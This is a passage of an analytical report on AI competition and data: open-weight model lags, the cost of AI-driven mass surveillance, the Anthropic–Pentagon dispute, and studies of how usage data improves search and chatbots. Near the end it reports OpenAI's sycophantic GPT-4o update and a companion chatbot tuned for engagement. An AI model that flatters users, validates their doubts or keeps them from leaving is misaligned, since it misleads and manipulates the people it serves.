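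Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the leader, which can keep its strongest model private or offer it only to selected customers. Even with full access, copying mainly helps the follower catch up. It would need better methods or data of its own to overtake the leader.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If private usage data were essential, developers without it should be falling further behind. Developers of open-weight models are a useful test because they give up much of their usage data. When a bank runs a Kimi model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, on its own computers, Moonshot gets no data on how the bank's employees use the model.

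*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best open-weight model from the United States, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags are not obviously growing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

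Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new type. The lag was 8.5 months for models that reason step by step. For models that work as agents, it was 4.8 months behind Anthropic's first and six months behind OpenAI's. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues describe a cycle in which one developer makes an advance, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance.

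Other measurements are less favourable:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.
- The forum post *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. The British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

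The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models train them to do well on the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but still preferred Fable for daily work. Developers of closed models may also have stronger unreleased models, which these comparisons cannot include.

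Even so, lags of three to ten months are hard to reconcile with the idea that usage data is an insurmountable barrier. They are weaker evidence about how much usage data helps. Tests tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, for which a developer needs users least, and distillation may have passed on some of what the leaders learned from their users. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included a full account of its training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those models benefited from distillation.

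A follower that is always three months behind could lose every customer who insists on the best model, but many customers evidently don't. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, lists an open-weight model that scores two points below Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI had handled for software developers at the end of March.

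### Computing power, capital and distribution

Many who doubt that data gives companies a lasting advantage still expect AI to concentrate in a few companies for other reasons. Asoni and colleagues counted about 1,600 companies selling AI applications and 85 developing general models, but only 30 renting out computing power, 20 designing chips and five manufacturing them. These counts don't measure market share, but they suggest that a newcomer's hardest negotiation may be over chips.

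Epoch AI's essay concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Clever methods can save computing power, but rich and poor companies can copy each other's published ideas, and rich ones can also hire the people who have them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

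Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and wrote the comparison with Cloutier, goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 percent of the computing power added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. Computing power costs them roughly $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. The profit pays for more training, which leads to better models and higher revenue.

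This cycle also reinforces itself, but it depends on money rather than data. A rival could receive a copy of every conversation ChatGPT has ever had and still be unable to afford the computers. The two cycles can also strengthen each other, since customers bring both revenue and data. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that if models begin to learn continuously from their work, the most widely used one will gain the most experience.

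Spending on computing power has not yet produced a proportionate lead. Dylan Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have a total capacity of 100 to 200 megawatts, compared with more than 5,000 for Anthropic by the end of 2026, yet they are only months behind. He says this is because even Anthropic's largest pretraining run used less than 200 megawatts at a time, while most of the company's capacity went to experiments. He also expects regulation, higher interest rates and delayed releases to slow the two leaders.

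Distribution, the means of getting a product to customers, is another advantage that better data may not overcome. In Asoni and colleagues' survey, more than half of the organisations that relied on a single system used ChatGPT, the first chatbot to become widely known. Asoni and colleagues advise managers to watch how companies bundle AI into products that customers already have. A company that adds an assistant to its office software gets users before the assistant has learned anything from them. Cloutier and colleagues similarly say they prefer Fable 5 because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

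### Surveillance without market power

Even if these arguments are right, surveillance does not get harder. They concern whether one AI company can stay ahead of another. A police force that wants to search its own records is not competing for customers, so an open-weight model six months behind the leading ones may well be good enough. Strong competition between developers protects customers from high prices, but it also makes it cheaper to have a model read an archive.

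Substitutes for usage data do not replace personal records. Synthetic text can help a model write better French, but it cannot show where a particular journalist spent last night, which her phone's location history can. That history is nonrival, so an advertiser, an insurer and a government can all use it at the same time. Jones and Tonetti see large gains from sharing data between firms, but they also find that firms left to themselves may not adequately respect people's privacy.

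## The case that cheap analysis of existing data is the greater danger

Some people worry less about which company wins the AI market than about what anyone with an archive of data can now do with it. They argue that governments have long collected far more data than they could examine, and that people kept some privacy because hiring analysts to examine it all was expensive. Schneier holds a version of this view and expects AI to turn mass surveillance into mass spying.

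In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, host Dwarkesh Patel argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in the United States but have been impractical because no agency has had the staff to watch every camera, compare every transaction or read every message. He thinks AI removes that bottleneck.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more concerned about agencies combining records. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he warns that AI can turn scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anybody's life. A list of the places where a phone spends the night may reveal little, but combined with browsing records and contacts, it might reveal an affair or an illness. Amodei wrote the statement during a dispute with the US military over this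 use of Anthropic's models.

Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supported Anthropic in that dispute. Their court brief, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), argues that AI can process in moments data that would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. This is an advocate's estimate, not a measurement, but simple arithmetic suggests the difference is at least that large.

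### The labour limit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting more data than people could read long before chatbots existed. The ACLU and CDT list press reports, going back to 2013, that the agency gathered nearly 200 million text messages and nearly 5 billion mobile phone location records a day. It also recorded every mobile phone call in at least two countries, including the Bahamas.

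At three seconds per text message, one person could read 9,600 in an eight-hour day, so reading the whole day's collection would take about 21,000 people. Patel puts the price of a good open-weight model that can also interpret images at 10 cents per million tokens. If a text message averages 20 tokens, such a model could read the same collection for about $400.

Collection was once a limit too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, observed in 2022 that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices. Smartphones, connected cars and web tracking had the same effect anyway. Consumer products removed the limit on collection, and AI is now weakening the limit on analysis.

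Before language models, agencies saved labour by having computers search messages for a name or list everyone who had called a particular number. Analysts then read only the results. But a keyword search misses people who avoid the keyword. A language model can pick out a conversation about organising a strike even if nobody in it uses the word "strike".

### Watching every camera and reading every message

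Patel estimates what it would cost to have a model watch every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. A day has 8,640 ten-second intervals, so the model would have to process

100 million cameras × 8,640 frames × 1,000 tokens = 864 trillion tokens a day

At 10 cents per million tokens, that costs $86.4 million a day, or about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. It would take 300 million people working eight-hour shifts to watch the same cameras, with one person per screen.

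He then assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. The bill would fall to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 he thinks it might be lower than the cost of remodelling the White House. He offers no evidence for this rate, and the forecast depends heavily on it. After four years at his rate, the bill would be about $3 million a year. Over the same period, it would fall to about $390 million if prices dropped threefold each year, and to about $2 billion if they halved each year.

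The relevant price for testing this trend is that of the cheapest model that can describe a car park as well as the one Patel had in mind. If he is right about the rate, that price should have fallen below 2 cents per million tokens by December 2026. The price of the newest models is a poor test because developers keep adding abilities that this task doesn't require.

A low price per token also doesn't guarantee that anyone could buy this many tokens. Monitoring Patel's cameras would take about 22 times as many tokens a day as Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing in August 2026. A government would probably have to build data centres before it could monitor all the cameras.

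But most cameras show an empty corridor or the same parked cars for most of the day. Simple motion detection could discard those frames before the model processed them. If it discarded nine in ten, the cost would drop to about $3 billion a year, even at current prices.

Text is far cheaper. Suppose each of the 340 million people in the United States produces 5,000 tokens a day, or about 3,750 words of messages, emails and posts. Reading all of it would take

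340 million people × 5,000 tokens = 1.7 trillion tokens a day

At the same price, that costs $170,000 a day, or about $62 million a year. This is 18 cents per person and about one five-hundredth of the cost of the cameras. The same work would take 10.6 million people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The text calculation doesn't depend on Patel's price trend. Even at ten times the price, reading everything would cost $620 million a year, which a large government could afford. Nor would it require many new data centres, since 1.7 trillion tokens is about 4 percent of what Fireworks was already processing each day.

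### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates cover only the cost of running a model once over data that the government already has on its own computers. They leave out several other expenses:

- **Access.** Shops, landlords and households own many of the cameras, and somebody would have to connect them. Phone and internet companies hold most private messages, some of them in encrypted form that the companies themselves cannot read.
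- **Storage.** If each camera frame takes up 100 kilobytes, a year of frames fills about 32 million terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a year's worth would cost more than $7 billion a year. A year of text would fit in about 3,000 terabytes and cost around $700,000.
- **Output.** Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose they charge four times as much. A 50-token note on every frame would add 20 percent to the cost of the cameras, or about $6 billion. A daily 100-token note on every person would add 8 percent to the cost of the text, or $5 million.
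- **Follow-up.** Suppose the software flags one person in 1,000 each day and an investigator spends an hour on each. That makes 340,000 cases a day, which would keep 42,500 investigators busy. If each cost $100,000 a year, the bill would exceed $4 billion, nearly 70 times the cost of reading the text.

Access is the biggest obstacle to the text case, because a government can't read messages it doesn't have. Labour would still limit follow-up, because a government that can read everything can't interview everybody, and frequent false flags would waste much of its investigators' time.

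It may not need to interview many people, though. The ACLU and CDT describe a US border agency's program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags vehicles for agents to stop and search. Software can also add a name to a watchlist without any investigator. People who believe software scans their messages may become more careful about what they write, even if nobody contacts them.

### Buying data without a warrant

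US agencies can solve part of the access problem by buying data. The company X-Mode, for example, paid app developers to include its code in their apps. When someone used one of those apps, the code sent the phone's location to X-Mode, which sold the data to customers that included the US military. The apps included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

The ACLU and CDT describe what agencies can do with such data. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see which tracked phones were inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying smartphone location data for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which its analysts could search with only internal approval. The NSA and several other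 military agencies have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

To obtain some of the same information from a phone company, the government would need a warrant, which is a judge's authorisation to search. The brief explains why, as of March 2026, agencies considered purchases exempt:

- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies may demand from companies that carry or store people's communications. It does not restrict what data brokers may sell.
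- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates several kinds of surveillance, but does not explicitly cover purchases. The Pentagon maintains that its purchases fall outside the act.
- The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that it does not protect some records that people share with a third party, such as a bank.

The Supreme Court limited that last exception in 2018. In *Carpenter v. United States*, it ruled that police need a warrant to get seven days of a person's location history from a phone company, partly because such records reveal so much. It's unclear whether this reasoning extends to data that a broker will sell to anyone. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow decision that doesn't address purchases. ODNI has suggested, among other theories, that the seller alone can consent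 to the sale.

The agencies' internal rules add few limits. A 2016 Pentagon manual counts any information the public can buy as "publicly available". It lets staff intentionally collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe that one of the department's functions requires it.

Under *Carpenter*, the Fourth Amendment protects some of the data Americans share with their bank, phone carrier or email provider, so Patel overstates the gap when he writes that it protects none. The Stored Communications Act also restricts access to stored email. Buying data therefore makes it easier to follow people's movements and browsing than to read their private messages.

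Agencies have other ways to get some messages. Under a provision called Section 702, the government collects the communications of nearly 300,000 foreign targets. According to ACLU and CDT, this brings in hundreds of millions of communications a year, including many from Americans in contact with a target, and analysts may search them without a warrant. That is still far less than the text calculation assumes.

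Cheap analysis could also make it easier to justify collecting more data. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to certain investigations. The government secretly interpreted this to include nearly all domestic call records, because some small part of them might be useful later. ACLU and CDT expect a similar argument for AI, that if a model can find hidden patterns in a huge collection, the whole collection may seem relevant. But the NSA collected those call records for nearly a decade without language models, so governments evidently don't need AI to make such arguments.

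### What a developer's refusal is worth

If many models can analyze an archive, the archive becomes the scarce asset. A phone company, data broker or police force with a mediocre model can learn more about people's movements than a developer with the best model and no location records. Power over people's privacy therefore shifts from those who develop models to those who hold data.

Anthropic has refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance. Patel expects that even if all three leading developers refused, by 2028 the government could use an open-weight model that was slightly worse but good enough to take notes on a camera feed. His timing looks cautious, since open-weight models have recently been three to ten months behind the leading ones. His cost estimate already assumes an open-weight model for simple reading.

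It also means that competition between developers can't protect privacy. Patel argues that a wider choice of suppliers makes surveillance easier, because one of them will probably agree to help. This is a reply to people who worry that, with only three leading AI companies, the government has few companies to pressure.

A refusal is also hard to enforce. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model, Claude. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because it may not know who is running the model.

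But refusing might still cause some delay, because replacing a supplier on classified systems can take time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance for top secret work. The leading models may also keep their advantage on harder work, such as building an accurate file on someone from bank records, photographs and ten years of messages. Unlike describing a camera frame, which is easy, this is a long task in which small errors accumulate.

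Patel values the refusal for a different reason. He thinks that once surveillance is cheap, the main protection left is a shared expectation that the government won't do it, and that a company strengthens this expectation by giving up business over the issue. It is hard to know how much this helps. The expectation might influence voters and officials, but it wouldn't stop an agency that works in secret.

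### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

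In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the department use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

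Amodei refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Whatever its terms, the deal showed how quickly the Pentagon could turn to another developer.

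### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

In Patel's summary, the Pentagon argues that the law already prohibits mass surveillance, so Anthropic's restriction is unnecessary. Amodei replies that the law has not caught up with AI, and gives the warrantless purchase of Americans' data as an example.

The Pentagon and Amodei may both be right about the law but disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon can say that it obeys the rules against spying on Americans and still, lawfully under its own interpretation, buy the location history of a million people and have a model look for patterns in it. Amodei would presumably call that mass surveillance. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow it unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

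The ACLU and CDT add that the government often decides in secret what is lawful. After September 2001, its lawyers approved a warrantless NSA wiretapping program, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect the government has spied on them also struggle to challenge the surveillance in court, because they usually can't prove it happened.

Anthropic's own position isn't completely clear either. The brief cites a New York Times report suggesting that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include Americans' messages collected under Section 702 of the act.

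The Pentagon has a better argument about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the military's business but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. He says elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use force.

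Patel accepts much of this, although he supports Anthropic's refusal. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war. No defence secretary could safely depend on such a supplier. Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have stopped buying from Anthropic, and objects only to its attempt to punish the company.

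The department also has good reasons to want this kind of analysis. An agency that lawfully intercepts 10 million foreign messages may find a planned attack only if something reads them all, and a model can do that even in languages few of the agency's analysts know. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and says national security agencies already use Claude widely for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. He does not estimate how much this has improved security, and much of the evidence is probably secret. Even a large benefit from reading foreign messages wouldn't show that agencies need to analyse the data of everyone in their own country.

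### Two courts disagree

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that:

- the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech
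- the government had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond before imposing the penalties
- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue, and the decision to designate it was arbitrary

Lin noted that the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, one of Hegseth's deputies told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. She thought this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. ABC News reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

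The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about military AI during an active conflict.

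On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao had already suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI models could justify treating them as a risk.

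The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the defence secretary's responsibility for judging the dangers of new technology.

Their decisions concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data. In an earlier ruling, Lin wrote that disputes about surveillance and the meaning of "all lawful uses" were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees and says they are questions for Congress.

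Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

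## Does more usage data still make AI systems better?

The best evidence comes from web search, where researchers have varied how much data a search engine could use or estimated from its records what more data would add. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants have published much less, mostly about their own successes.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, wanted to know why Google's share of the search market is so large. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They then assigned people at random to a control group or one of three treatments:

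- They asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Bing.
- They offered a second group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then choose again without payment. At $10, 58 percent of the Google users switched, and a third of those kept Bing afterwards.
- They offered a third group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone. Of the Google users, 81 percent accepted. Two months later 46 percent of those who had accepted were still on Bing.

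A fair number of people use Google because they have never properly tried Bing. Two thirds of those who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. Inertia matters too. In the third group, 42 percent of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered, slightly more than the 38 percent who said they preferred it. But most people who tried Bing for two weeks went back to Google, and about a quarter of Google users wouldn't switch even for $25.

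The extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to try it, putting the most relevant links last. These users noticed and rated the results as worse, but Bing's share in this group was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could easily be chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. In the simple model of the learning loop, this suggests that *b*, the response of users to quality, is low for search, at least over a few weeks.

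### What Google's clicks would add to Bing

Allcott and colleagues also used Bing's logs to estimate how much its results improve with data. They followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the logs in the previous year, measuring how often users clicked the top result over the next year. Click rates can change for reasons unrelated to data. For example, people who search for a news story on the first day may want to read about it, while people who search later may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

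The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. According to the fitted formula, the first 100 searches for a phrase raise its click rate by about 3 percentage points, and the next 9,900 raise it by about 4. If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

If quality is measured by click rate, the formula implies that 1 percent more data makes Bing about 0.04 percent better. Because users respond only weakly to better quality, the feedback from data adds only about 1 percent to any change in market share, a loop gain of about 0.01. When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Bing all of Google's click data, Google's share stayed at 88.9 percent.

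The researchers call this part of their work speculative. It extrapolates from new search terms to established ones, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as affording a bigger index of the web. The estimate of *b* is also imprecise, although the effect of data stayed small even when they assumed the strongest response their experiment allowed. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

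### Rare queries at a small search engine

Bing is already large, so we may not learn much about a newcomer from its logs. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that closed within days of the test in April 2020.

The researchers sorted a week of German searches into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 queries from each. The search engine Cliqz then produced results for every query using 12 different amounts of past click data, from all of it down to a thousandth, without changing its algorithm. The researchers hired 589 people to rate a sample of the results from five of those amounts on a scale of 1 to 7, along with Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. The raters weren't told which search engine had produced which results.

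For the three most popular groups of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, quality was much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. People typed each query in these two groups only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 percent of the traffic. Google's results got only slightly worse as queries became rarer.

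Part of the loss for rare queries came from Cliqz returning empty pages, which the researchers gave the lowest rating. The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* reports that Cliqz returned an empty page for 250 of the 493 rated queries with 1 percent of its data, and for 16 with all of it. Google and Bing always returned something.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because a search engine with less data would also train a worse algorithm. But the way they removed data has the opposite effect. They multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so a page that users had clicked only once for a query lost that click even at the 90 percent level. Deleting a tenth of the clicks at random would have spared nine in ten of these pages. Rare queries depend on such pages the most, so the experiment probably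 exaggerates how steeply the quality of their results was still rising with more data. It's hard to say by how much, because Cliqz also used clicks from similar queries.

### Losing the market leader's suggestions

The third experiment concerns the suggestions that appear while someone types a search query. For *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) worked with a Chinese technology company that mixed its own suggestions with some from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company withheld the search engine's suggestions from a random subset of a group of more than two million users.

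Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less. The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks, then shrank to around 4 percent by the end. Lei and colleagues think the loss shrank because the company's system, without the leader's suggestions, collected more clicks of its own and learned from them. The loss was also smaller for queries that users had already searched for many times, which supports this explanation. They also checked whether people had got used to worse suggestions, but the loss shrank among new users too.

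This fits both sides of the argument about data. The leader's data was clearly useful, but a smaller company made up about half of the difference in four months with its own data. The worse suggestions didn't make people search less, so the company kept receiving the queries it needed to improve. A company with a few thousand users instead of 100 million would presumably have caught up much more slowly.

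### Why the findings differ

The studies of Bing and Cliqz agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that data helps and that each additional search helps less than the one before. Their conclusions differ mostly because the two companies started with different amounts of data. Bing has enough traffic to have seen many rare queries before, and raters in the Cliqz experiment found that Bing's results for rare queries held up fairly well. Google's data would therefore help Bing less than it would help Cliqz, which had often seen a rare query once or not at all.

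"Rare" also means different things in the Bing and Cliqz data. Allcott and colleagues counted a query as rare if Bing received it fewer than 100 times in a year, which covered about 39 percent of searches. The rarest queries at Cliqz appeared once in a week among far fewer users, and some were probably common on Google. A larger share of queries is rare on a small search engine because it receives fewer searches.

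The studies conflict on popular queries. Bing's click rate kept rising up to 10,000 searches, while the ratings of Cliqz's results levelled off. This may be because the ratings were less sensitive. Someone who is "completely satisfied" with a list of five links can't give a better list a higher score, but over millions of searches a slightly better first link will get more clicks.

The suggestions experiment may be consistent with Cliqz even though the loss came mainly from popular categories of content, because a popular category can contain many rare queries. The leader also supplied finished suggestions, not click records. Those suggestions reflect what many people had typed, so it makes sense that they would be most useful on subjects that many people search for.

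A lack of usage data is probably a serious barrier for a new search engine and a minor one for an established rival. Neither result transfers directly to chatbots. The Cliqz and suggestions experiments took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Bing logs end in January 2023. Search engines then had much less information to draw on when handling a question they had never seen than language models have now.

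### How use becomes a training signal

A chatbot's developer has to turn what users do into training data. This is easiest when users correct the chatbot's mistakes. For example, if a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong one and pastes in the version that worked, the developer can fine-tune the model to give the working formula when someone makes the same request.

Often, though, the developer knows only that a user preferred one answer to another. It can use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula is

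probability that a user prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The developer then uses reinforcement learning: the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply the scores in a similar way.

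Improving a model with human feedback doesn't necessarily take many users. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe using about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Many of the prompts came from customers. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, training on a few tens of thousands of prompts helped more than making the model 100 times larger. A competitor could also hire 40 contractors to do this work.

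### Published results from coding tools and chatbots

Coding assistants get a clearer signal, since a programmer either accepts a suggested line or keeps typing. Cursor, a code editor, described in September 2025 how it retrains its suggestion model on these reactions. Its example of a reward is 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, minus 0.25 when the user rejects it and zero when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

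0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so the model learns not to interrupt when its estimate of *p* is lower, and nobody has to write a rule for that.

Cursor reported that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and that the acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Users therefore accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. That is useful to people who write code all day, but it isn't evidence that the model had become better at programming.

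The method needs a steady supply of users, because training works best on reactions to what the current model has just suggested. A record of the suggestions users accepted last year would be a poor substitute, as would copying a rival's answers. Cursor said its model handled more than 400 million requests a day and that it could release a version and collect the data for the next one within two hours.

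More traffic lets a company test changes faster. Suppose a large company wants to tell whether a new version raises the acceptance rate of its suggestions from 30 to 31 percent. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, it needs to show about 34,000 suggestions from each version. If one request in 100 produces a suggestion, a company with 400 million requests a day could finish the test in under half an hour. A rival with a thousandth of the traffic would need about 17 days. The rival could still run such tests occasionally, but it would do better to look for bigger improvements.

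The largest published gain from usage data comes from a companion chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research trained a reward model on signs that users wanted to continue a conversation. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30 percent.

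This is a very strong result for the learning loop, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot got better. People may talk for longer because they enjoy the conversation, or because the chatbot has become good at stopping them from leaving.

These are all companies' reports about their own products. A company that retrained a model on user feedback and saw no improvement would be unlikely to publish the result.

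### When users approved of a worse model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. The update had included newer data, changes to memory, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

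For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count 0.3 times as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.06 to 0.97. If the same ratings count 0.5 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10.

More data would not have fixed this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. With ten times as many ratings, OpenAI would only have measured more precisely how people rate responses that flatter them.

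The tests before release didn't catch the problem either. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the favourable trial results. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The flywheel can keep turning even when the product is getting worse. If people prefer flattery, a more flattering chatbot attracts more users and more ratings in favour of flattery. In this case the flattery was so obvious that users complained within days, but a milder version might have stayed in place.

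### Who trains on conversations

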